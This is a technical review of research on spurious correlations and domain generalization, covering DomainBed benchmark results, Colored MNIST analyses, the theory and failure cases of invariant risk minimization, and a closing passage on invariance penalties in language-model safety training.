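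More counterexamples help more reliably. Deng and colleagues prove that, in their network, the initial pulls on the cue cancel when there are as many counterexamples as examples that fit the cue. They also trained on balanced subsets of real data, which raised worst-group accuracy from 70.0% to 86.9% on Waterbirds and from 45.0% to 86.1% on CelebA. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy rose only from 58.2% to 64.7%, and average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 83.7%.

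The evidence on regularisation is mixed. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced worst-group error in large models trained with reweighting, whereas Puli and colleagues found that models still relied on the cue with such a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that the penalty can itself cause this reliance. They studied linear regression with squared error, where the cue adds no information once the model has the core feature. With enough data and no penalty, reliance on the cue averages zero, but adding a penalty shifts some weight onto the cue because splitting weight between correlated features makes the penalty smaller.

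Fitting the example from the start of this section by squared error gives the invariant feature a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0. Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights changes their contributions to 0.67 and 0.30. Bombari and Mondelli also show that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance on the cue still rises with the penalty, so tuning for average performance results in some reliance on the cue. In the models they studied, excess capacity acts like an additional penalty.

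The choice of optimiser also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent on an artificial task with a simple cue and a harder true rule. Models trained with Adam learned more of the true rule and less of the cue. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger steps make models more robust to spurious cues.

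A cue that is harder to learn than the intended feature may do little damage even if it is common. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, built a task of classifying pictures as animals or plants, where the label correlated with whether the picture came from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier on pretrained features could not identify the continent better than chance. They measured a cue's harm by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that an ordinary model and a reweighted one gave to the right labels in the worst group. This was 0.22 for animals and plants, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA. The Waterbirds value fell when they added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds.

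The evidence is thinner for large pretrained models. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that the role of simplicity bias in such models remains underexplored, and that earlier measures of it had not been validated on them. Whether a pretrained model first picks up the intended feature or the cue should depend on which one its existing representation makes easier to read. Bell and colleagues' measure was 1.00 for the language model BERT on CivilComments but −0.15 on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Jia and Wu's experiments with reward marks don't settle the question, because their models sometimes got unmarked questions wrong. The models may have used the mark because they learned it earlier in training, or because it helped on the harder questions.

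## What did the domain-generalization benchmarks find, and what did they measure?

On DomainBed, a widely used benchmark, methods that search for invariant features did not beat standard training in new environments, even though they ought to if standard training keeps environment-specific cues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because earlier comparisons of such methods had used different networks, data and ways of choosing settings.

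### The DomainBed experiment

DomainBed contains seven collections of images, each divided into three to six environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn, trained networks on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out one. They compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM and CORAL. CORAL pushes the features from different environments towards the same mean and covariance. For each method and held-out environment, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

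The table gives the percentage of correct answers in held-out environments, as reported in the first version of the paper (July 2020). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the hyperparameters by accuracy on examples set aside from the training environments.

| Collection | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour agrees with the label | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
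| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| PACS | Art, cartoon, photograph or sketch | 85.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product picture or photograph | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from clip art to quick drawings | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
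| Average | | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |

CORAL had the highest average, 0.2 points above ERM. IRM was a point below ERM, but most of that gap comes from DomainNet. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 71.1% and ERM 71.3%.

The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021 covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks, and its averages are slightly different: 66.6% for ERM, 65.4% for IRM and 67.5% for CORAL. No method's improvement over ERM was statistically significant. The DomainBed figures below come from the first version unless noted.

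Some of this parity follows from the set-up. As the published version points out, most of the rival methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty close to zero. A search over settings can therefore select a method that is nearly the same as ERM. The baseline was also strong. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, more than any rival method added.

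Data augmentation also helped ERM in DomainBed to discard cues. For the five collections of natural images, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained every method on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the pictures, and turned about one in ten grey. They describe such augmentation as a way to remove features. Someone who already knows that colour is unreliable can deal with it before training by recolouring the pictures. They used no augmentation on the two MNIST collections, where the unreliable feature is known in advance and removing it by hand would defeat the purpose of the test.

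### Different pictures or different answers

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge the main limit of the comparison. They write that, outside Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters how the pictures look but probably not which label is correct for a given picture. For example, a sketch of a giraffe looks unlike a photograph of one, but "giraffe" is the correct label for both. In Colored MNIST, however, the correct label for the same red digit changes from one environment to another.

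Ahuja and colleagues distinguished two cases, and six of the seven collections roughly fit the one that favours ERM. These six collections test whether a network recognises familiar objects when their appearance changes, but not whether it has stopped using a cue.

They are right to say only "probably", because natural images can contain cues that nobody designed. Terra Incognita contains pictures from fixed wildlife cameras, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite the paper that introduced it as evidence that networks learn cues from object backgrounds. A network could learn that pictures of a certain clearing usually show coyotes. At a new location that clearing is absent, so the background adds noise to the network's score. A reversed cue would instead push the score towards the wrong answer almost every time.

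*NICO++*, a later benchmark of 200,000 images, came with separate measures for changes in how images look and changes in how they relate to the labels. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), *NICO++* showed that earlier collections covered only a narrow range of shifts.

### Colored MNIST, one environment at a time

ERM's 52.0% score on Colored MNIST is an average of three very different results. Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three environments, and shape agrees in 75% of images in each. When one environment is held out, how often colour agrees with the label in the other two combined determines how much weight the best predictor gives to colour.

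When the 90% environment is the test, the training environments have a pooled rate of 45%. Colour gets a negative weight too small to override shape, so the predictor should be right 75% of the time. When the 80% environment is the test, the pooled rate is 50%, so colour gets no weight and the predictor should again be right 75% of the time. When the 10% environment is the test, the predictor follows colour, as before, and should be right only 10% of the time.

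The next table compares these predictions with the measured percentages. Its last two columns show the results when the hyperparameters are chosen using data from the held-out environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection.

| Colour's agreement rate in the held-out environment | Prediction | ERM | IRM | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
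| 80% | 75 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 53.3 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

The pooled rule predicts ERM's results to within about two points, and the remaining shortfall is small enough to come from digits that the network fails to recognise. ERM does slightly worse in the 90% environment than in the 80% one, and the gap is wider in the published version (71.7% against 72.9%). The small negative weight on colour would have this effect, because on an unclear digit it shifts the prediction away from the label that colour suggests, and in the 90% environment colour is usually right.

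On Colored MNIST, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% in the reversed environment. ERM matched the other methods, but these scores mean that all nine followed colour, including those designed to avoid it.

A method can even raise its average by using the cue. In the published version, a method called ARM had the highest average on Colored MNIST, 56.2%, against 51.5% for ERM. ARM computes a summary of the environment from a batch of images and supplies it to the classifier. It scored 82.0% when the 90% environment was held out, which is more than shape alone allows, so it must have used colour there. It scored 10.2% when the reversed environment was held out.

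### Choosing the hyperparameters

Oracle selection changes the ranking because it changes which of the 20 networks gets reported. In the published version, the strength of IRM's penalty varied at random between 0.1 and 100,000. Some networks behaved much like ERM, while others relied mostly on shape. With the reversed environment held out, a network that relies on colour scores about 85% on spare examples from the training environments, and one that relies on shape scores at most 75%, so selection on the training environments picks the colour network. On examples from the reversed environment, the colour network would score about 10% and the shape network about 75%, so oracle selection picks the shape network.

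ERM has no penalty to adjust, and varying its learning rate and batch size affects its reliance on colour only indirectly. The best of its 20 networks reached 30.0% accuracy in the reversed environment, compared with 65.2% for IRM's best. This difference accounts for nearly all of IRM's 11.7-point lead on the Colored MNIST average.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider oracle selection invalid for benchmarking because it requires data from the environment that is supposed to be new. Still, the result shows that the search produced networks that mostly ignored colour, although their training-set accuracy gave no reason to choose them. IRM had no such advantage on DomainBed's other six datasets, where it averaged 69.0% with oracle selection, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

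DomainBed includes a third way of choosing hyperparameters, which imitates the test without using test data. For each training environment, it trains a network on the other training environments and scores it on the one left out. On Colored MNIST, this method did worse than ordinary selection. In the published version, ERM scored 50.0%, 50.1% and 10.0% in the three environments.

The agreement rates may explain this. When the 90% environment is the test, the 80% and 10% environments are left for training. A network trained only on the 80% environment follows colour and is right about 10% of the time in the 10% environment. A network trained only on the 10% environment learns to predict the opposite of what colour indicates, and is right about 20% of the time in the 80% environment. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% in both, so the procedure gives higher scores to settings that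 fail to train. When the reversed environment is the test, colour predicts the label in the same direction in both remaining environments, so leaving one out does not reveal whether a network relies on colour.

More elaborate rules have not solved the problem. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a rule that started with 64 hyperparameter combinations per task and kept the 16 with the best pooled accuracy. From those 16, it picked the combination with the highest accuracy on left-out training environments, after subtracting a penalty for variation between those environments. Zaveri developed the rule on two collections, then tested it unchanged on two others with 14 held-out environments. The average gain over pooled selection was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. The rule did better than pooled selection in five environments and worse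 in nine.

That interval is too wide to prove the two rules equivalent, and none of the collections has a known cue that reverses. The underlying difficulty, which Zaveri identifies, is that training environments may not differ from each other in the same ways that they differ from the next environment. This difficulty applies to cues as well.

### The same pictures, rearranged

Regrouping the same images is one way to test whether the benchmark's design produced the parity. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) did this with PACS in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*. They merged its seven classes into two, "urban" (dog, guitar, house, person) and "non-urban" (elephant, giraffe, horse). One environment had urban cartoons and non-urban paintings, and another had urban paintings and non-urban cartoons. The photographs stayed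 as a third environment.

When either mixed environment is held out, a picture's style determines its label in one training environment and does not vary in the other. ERM correctly classified 31.2% and 42.8% of the held-out pictures, which is worse than chance. When the photographs are held out, the style cues in the two mixed environments cancel out, and ERM correctly classified 97.6%. IRM did no better, with 30.3%, 39.0% and 94.9% on the same three tests.

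On the ordinary PACS, ERM is right on more than 85% of held-out pictures, even though it has to choose among seven classes. This shows that style did little harm in that arrangement, but not that the network disregards style. A similar regrouping of VLCS lowered ERM's accuracy to 37.9% and 47.1%. The VLCS environments are all collections of photographs, so even slight differences between photograph collections can serve as a cue.

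Salaudeen and Koyejo also added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST and used oracle selection throughout. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added environment, ERM scored 16.3% in the 10% environment. When it agreed 20% of the time, ERM scored 52.6%. Both cases had the same number of training environments, so the improvement came from adding one in which the cue was reversed.

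The pooled rule predicts the direction of this change but overestimates its size. In the second version, the best predictor would rely on shape whichever environment is held out, so it should score 75% in all four. The table shows the results.

| Colour's agreement rate in the held-out environment | Pooled rate in the other three | Colour's weight in the best predictor | ERM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
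| 90% | 37% | −0.55 | 58.4% |
| 80% | 40% | −0.41 | 67.0% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 64.2% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.55 | 52.6% |

In every row, the small weight left on colour has the wrong sign for the held-out environment. Accuracy was lowest where that weight was largest and colour was most often misleading. In the first version, the leftover weight helps in three of the four held-out environments, and ERM scored between 72.8% and 74.7% there, so the networks could evidently recognise the digits well enough. These results fit the earlier point that a cue that no longer decides clear cases can still cause errors on unclear ones, although four accuracies are too few to establish the pattern.

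### Accuracy on the line

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked whether their data sets were the right ones, and suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. *WILDS*, a later benchmark, took this more realistic approach with ten real-world data sets, including satellite images and tissue samples. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* summarises the WILDS result as a persistent drop in accuracy under natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

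A network may do worse on slides from a new hospital because it relied on a cue that now misleads it, or because the new slides are blurrier. Researchers can't tell which from the drop in accuracy alone, so they looked at how accuracy varies across many models. On many benchmarks, models that do better on new examples from the training environments also do better in the held-out ones. This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*, because the models fall near a straight line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Many people took it as evidence that harmful cues are rare in practice, because a model that gained its accuracy in training from cues that later fail should fall below the line.

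Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw a different conclusion from the same pattern. They derive conditions under which a change of environment can reveal that a model relies on spurious correlations, and they show that when those conditions hold, the two accuracies should not have a strong positive relation. Most leading benchmarks do have this relation, so they conclude that these benchmarks lack the shifts needed to test for such reliance.

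In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, a model that relies on colour can still be more accurate than one that relies on shape in a held-out environment that differs from the training ones. In training, a model that follows colour is right 85% of the time and a model that follows shape is right 75% of the time. If colour agrees with the label 78% of the time in the held-out environment, the colour model is still more accurate there, by 78% to 75%, although its advantage comes entirely from a cue. The shape model is more accurate only if colour's agreement rate in the held-out environment drops below 75%.

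The conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* adds an audit of leading data sets. Most still showed accuracy on the line, and only a few met the conditions. The paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how a cue relates to the answer.

A benchmark without harmful shifts may be a fair sample of the world. If cues seldom reverse in practice, someone deploying a model has little reason to worry about them, although Salaudeen argues in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that some critical situations require models that are more robust to such cues. Even if the benchmark is representative, good accuracy on it doesn't support the invariance argument, because a model can rely fully on a cue that never fails in the held-out environments and still do well there.

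A positive slope between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy in the test does not rule out cues. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained many models on versions of Colored MNIST, all with colour as a cue, and tested them where colour was less closely tied to the label. When few training labels were wrong, the two accuracies rose together. When many were wrong, the models that did better on the training distribution did worse in the test. The negative relation appeared when models had fitted the noisy labels completely, and stopping training early restored the positive one.

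A single slope for the whole test set can also hide opposite trends within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which better models did worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. A search like this will turn up some groups by chance, but the size of these groups and the recognisable content their pictures shared make chance a less likely explanation.

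Benchmarks with a known cue, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, also need auditing because they don't necessarily test reliance on that cue. Bell and colleagues, for example, measured no harm from the cue in MultiNLI.

### Environments the model has already seen

The usual definition of domain generalization requires the test environment to be absent from training, but *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that this requirement doesn't cover pretraining. Except for those used on the MNIST collections, the networks in DomainBed were pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each style in PACS, ERM scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. Photographs may be easier to classify anyway, but they were also the one held-out style included in the networks' earlier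 training. The same advantage probably contributed to the 97.6% on photographs in the rearranged PACS.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* suggests starting from networks pretrained without labels and testing each trained model in several environments. It also warns that, under DomainBed's rules, information about the test data can leak in through the researcher's choice of hyperparameter range.

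Pretraining on web images makes the difficulty worse, because they include paintings, cartoons and sketches. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, is known for its accuracy on drawings and other renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested whether this accuracy comes from broad training or from having seen renditions. After removing duplicates from LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, it used a classifier to pick out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. CLIP did significantly worse on renditions when trained on the natural images alone.

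This kind of overlap, called domain contamination, occurs when the training data includes pictures in the same style as the test pictures, even if it includes none of the test pictures themselves. In the experiment, tens of millions of natural images were not enough for CLIP to recognise objects equally well in other styles, so its accuracy on renditions depended on having renditions in the training data. A high score in a supposedly new environment may therefore reflect what the training data covered, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model has extracted what is common to all environments.

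Researchers can try to separate the two explanations after the fact. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) scores each test picture by how closely a pretrained model matches it with the text of its label. It then uses a threshold on this score to divide five DomainBed datasets into an "in-pretraining" part and an "out-of-pretraining" part. The division is useful but indirect, because a low score can mean the picture is unfamiliar or its label is wrong, and most labels at the very lowest scores were wrong.

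### Re-runs and newer methods

ERM and IRM were still nearly tied in 2026. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) froze the network's feature extractor so that differences between methods would come from what they optimise. ERM and IRM both scored 62.2% on PACS. They scored 74.3% and 74.5%, respectively, on VLCS, and 56.5% and 56.1% on Office-Home. Freezing the features lowers both methods' accuracy, especially on sketches, but leaves their order almost unchanged.

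Some newer methods do beat ERM. The method proposed in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* gained 2.1 to 4.2 points on average over recent alternatives. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% on PACS for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best newer method. That method uses a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input to some of several specialised parts, so some of the gain may come from the architecture. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) cites DomainBed's finding that many claimed gains disappear under matched conditions, so it compares its method with an unmodified ERM instead of with numbers from other papers.

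Even a real gain on these collections would not show whether a method discards environment-specific cues. Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods that use environment labels are most promising when a cue is simple and shifts strongly, as in Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. The shifts in DomainBed's natural images are subtler and more complicated, which weakens the conditions these methods need. A method could therefore fail on PACS and still remove a simple cue, or succeed on PACS for reasons unrelated to cues.

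Versions of a benchmark that share a name can also test different things. In Zhou and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, ERM reached 90% accuracy in the shifted environment with 2,000 training examples, and IRM reached 91%. A network given only grey images reached 93%, which would be impossible on the original benchmark, where a quarter of the test labels are wrong. Shape was a more reliable cue in the new version, and colour lowered ERM's accuracy by only three points.

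Many recent comparisons leave out Colored MNIST. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows DomainBed's protocol on the five collections of natural images. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) trained 540 networks with five methods, including ERM and IRM, on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. A method can rank first in comparisons like these without being tested in an environment known to reverse a cue.

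## Do methods designed to find invariant features succeed where standard training fails?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can remove a cue that pooled training keeps, but it needs training environments that differ in the right ways, and its usual implementation can fail even then. In DomainBed's tests on Colored MNIST, IRM made little use of colour only when its hyperparameters were chosen using data from the environment where the colour-label correlation was reversed.

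### The objective and the penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, IRM looks for the pair $(\Phi, w)$ with the smallest sum of errors, $\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)$, among the pairs that meet the condition

$$R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(v\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e.$$

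The sum is ordinary training error, as in ERM. The condition requires $w$ to be the best classifier for those features in each environment separately. If $\Phi$ extracts colour, the best classifier is more confident in the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time than in the one where it agrees 80%, so no single $w$ satisfies the condition. If $\Phi$ extracts only shape, the same $w$ is best in both. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), by one of the four researchers who introduced IRM, restates the condition as a requirement that, given the extracted features, the identity of the environment adds no information about the label.

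This problem is hard to solve directly, because every change to $\Phi$ means finding the best classifier again in each environment. In the practical version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ produces the final score and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The gradient measures how the error in environment $e$ would change if we scaled all the scores slightly up or down. It is zero when no such rescaling would reduce the error. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary error.

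An example shows how this penalises colour. Labels are +1 and −1, error is half the squared difference between output and label, and the predictor outputs 0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other, which is the best colour-only predictor for the two training environments pooled. Its gradient is −0.07 in the 90% environment, where larger scores would reduce the error, and +0.07 in the 80% environment, where smaller scores would. Under ERM these gradients cancel, so the predictor doesn't change. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so both add to the penalty. A predictor that outputs ±0.5 according to shape has a gradient of zero in both environments, so it incurs no penalty.

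Summed over the two environments, the colour predictor's error is 0.51 and the shape predictor's is 0.75. The colour predictor's squared gradients sum to only 0.0098, so the shape predictor has the lower total of error plus penalty only if $\lambda$ is above about 24. A predictor that always outputs zero also has no penalty, and only its higher error rules it out.

### The original Colored MNIST experiment

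Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the 90% and 80% environments and tested them on the reversed one. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs and the best accuracy possible using shape alone.

| Training method | Training environments | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible with shape alone | 75% | 75% |

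IRM was 16.6 points less accurate than standard training in the training environments but 49.8 points more accurate in the reversed environment, where it scored about six points below a network that never had access to colour. Pooled training would have used colour however the two training environments were weighted. IRM could ignore colour because its penalty depends on how the rate of agreement between colour and label varies across environments, as well as on the average rate.

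Kamath and colleagues point out that the experiment favoured IRM. A random search chose IRM's hyperparameters by picking the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test one, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. When they reran the comparison with squared error and 100 random settings for each method, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test error than ERM. But the IRMv1 network that did best on its own training objective did worse in the reversed environment than always outputting zero.

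### When the practical version prefers the cue

IRMv1 has some problems that better tuning would not solve. Kamath and colleagues show this with a two-bit example in which shape is more reliable (90%) than colour (80% and 75%). The full IRM objective selects the shape-only predictor, but IRMv1 with a very strong penalty selects one whose error in the reversed environment is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM. The IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and colour agree and 0.29 when they conflict, while ERM's outputs 0.94 and 0.45. The invariance penalty has therefore made the predictor rely more on colour.

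This happens because IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the scores together would help, while the full objective checks each score separately. In this example, the condition for a zero penalty is linear in colour's agreement rate, so a predictor that satisfies it at two different rates satisfies it at every rate. Adding environments beyond those two therefore rules out no more predictors, and some of the predictors that remain use colour.

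Among the predictors that pass, IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest average error. This is the shape-only predictor if colour's pooled agreement rate is between about 29% and 71%. Outside that range, it is a predictor that uses colour. The pooled rate therefore still affects which predictor IRMv1 selects, although the method was meant to prevent this. With real networks and coloured digits, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

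Sampling noise causes a different problem. Suppose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, but the rates in finite samples are 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. Shape then also appears to vary between environments, and only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the constraint exactly. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

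Results also depend on the spread of the true weights. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, compared IRMv1 with ERM in four regression set-ups with randomly drawn true weights. IRMv1 did better in all four when the spread was 0.35, and worse in all four when it was 0.1. They suspect that IRMv1 performs poorly when the best weights are far from the fixed value of 1.

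### How many environments IRM needs

Colored MNIST has one designed cue. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that with many cues, the number of environments is the main constraint. In its model, each example has a label of +1 or −1, some invariant features and $d_e$ environmental features. All the features are noisy. For a given label, the average value of an environmental feature changes between environments, while that of an invariant feature stays the same. The learner observes a mixture of these features and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments.

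If the mixture and the predictor are both linear, the best invariant predictor is the solution to the IRM problem if and only if

$$E > d_e.$$

If there are at most $d_e$ training environments and their averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM condition and has lower training error than the best invariant predictor. Even an exact solution to the full IRM problem would therefore use environmental features.

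Several varying cues can add up to a stable one. Suppose each image has two environmental features, colour and border, with noise of variance 1. For images labelled +1, colour averages 5 in one environment and −1 in the other, while border averages −1 and 2 respectively. For images labelled −1, the signs are reversed. Each cue therefore points the wrong way in one environment. But colour plus twice the border averages 3 in both, because 5 − 2 = 3 and −1 + 4 = 3. The noise in this sum is also the same in both, so the best classifier based on it is the same too, and the IRM condition holds.

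This sum gives the wrong label 9% of the time in both training environments. If the invariant feature averages 1 with noise of variance 1, it gives the wrong label 16% of the time, so the sum does better in both environments while ignoring the invariant feature. In a third environment where colour averages 1 and border −2, the sum averages −3 and gives the wrong label 91% of the time. Training on that environment as well would reveal that the sum is unstable, since no weighted sum of the two cues is stable across all three.

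Colour and border each fail in some training environment, as the first premise of the invariance argument requires, but training still favours a combination of them. The premise would have to cover combinations of cues too, and there are far more combinations to check than single cues.

Rosenfeld and colleagues improve on the earlier theorem, in which the number of environments needed grows with the dimension of the raw input. For photographs, that could mean one environment for every pixel value. Their count depends only on the number of environmental features behind the pixels, $d_e$, but they still expect the number of environments, $E$, to be much smaller than $d_e$ in realistic data. Curved relationships can require more environments. For polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number needed grows as $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the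 degree of the polynomial. With 100 inputs and a quadratic relationship, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

### Invariant in training, ERM elsewhere

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has a near-zero IRMv1 penalty but still uses environment-specific cues. The points from each training environment form a cloud around that environment's average environmental features. The predictor uses only invariant features within a ball around each cloud and uses all features everywhere else, as ERM would.

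Almost no training examples fall outside the balls. With 100 environmental features and balls whose squared radius is twice the typical squared distance from the centre, the bound on their share is $e^{-12.5}$, or about four in a million. The penalty also shrinks exponentially, so distinguishing this predictor from a truly invariant one could take exponentially many examples. But in an environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the cues there are strongly reversed, it is almost always wrong.

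The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. The predictor still fails in the same way as one that keeps a cue and adds exceptions, though here the exceptions cover almost the whole training set. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that good behaviour requires training environments that roughly cover the space of possible ones, and that ERM could then be expected to do just as well.

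### Where IRM has an advantage

Despite these results, IRM can still help in some cases. Ahuja and colleagues compare how much data the two methods need. When ERM converges on the right predictor, IRM needs a similar amount of data and has no advantage. When ERM keeps the cue however much data it has, IRM gets within a distance $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor, provided the environments are varied enough. The number of examples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as much data under this guarantee.

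IRM can outperform ERM and still do only slightly better than guessing. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour and label shared a hidden cause, IRM misclassified 45% of images in the reversed environment, while ERM misclassified 70%.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on text under favourable conditions. They ran each text through DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that they kept frozen. ERM and IRMv1 trained only a linear classifier on its output, so both methods had the same features and the same number of weights. The tasks were to judge whether a book review was helpful, sort news articles by topic and tell thrillers from romances by plot. For each task, they created a cue in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and selecting examples in which an existing feature matched the label.

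IRM's lead over ERM on reversed cues varied widely between these set-ups. On book reviews with label-dependent words, ERM's accuracy was 11.7% and IRM's was 67.2%. On film plots with a hidden common cause, ERM's was 62.2% and IRM's was 69.1%. The frozen model's features were therefore good enough to do the task without the cue, and the training objective determined whether the classifier relied on it.

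They also varied how much the two training environments differed. IRM relies on this difference, so without it, IRM behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Weakening the intended signal with wrong labels made ERM rely more on the cue but had little effect on IRM.

Another experiment used a naturally occurring cue, the association between gender and profession in online biographies. The classifiers had to distinguish a typically male profession from a typically female one. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

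Removing a cue did more harm when the cue carried meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 87.0% when the name matched the sentiment and 57.4% when it didn't. A strong IRM penalty narrowed the gap, to 72.6% and 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

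In all these tests, the researchers knew the cue and built two environments in which its strength differed. Natural divisions of data seem to work less well. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a study by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) that found little benefit from IRM when the environments were existing genres of text, and more when they were built to vary a known bias. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which proposes a related method for language models, builds its environments from logically equivalent problems because reasoning data don't come divided that way.

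### Invariance penalties in language-model training

The text classifiers had a frozen language model and one trainable layer, so their results provide little evidence about training a whole model to generate text. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and treated different wordings of the same request as environments. A program could check the answers to some wordings, such as multiple-choice questions. Other wordings were open-ended, often with text designed to get round the model's safety training, and another model graded the answers.

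The baseline penalty was V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalises differences in average error between environments. It made the model less consistent. The share of safety requests the model handled correctly in every wording fell from 71.2% without the penalty to 35.4% with it. On mathematics, where a program could check most answers, the share fell only from 64.6% to 60.7%.

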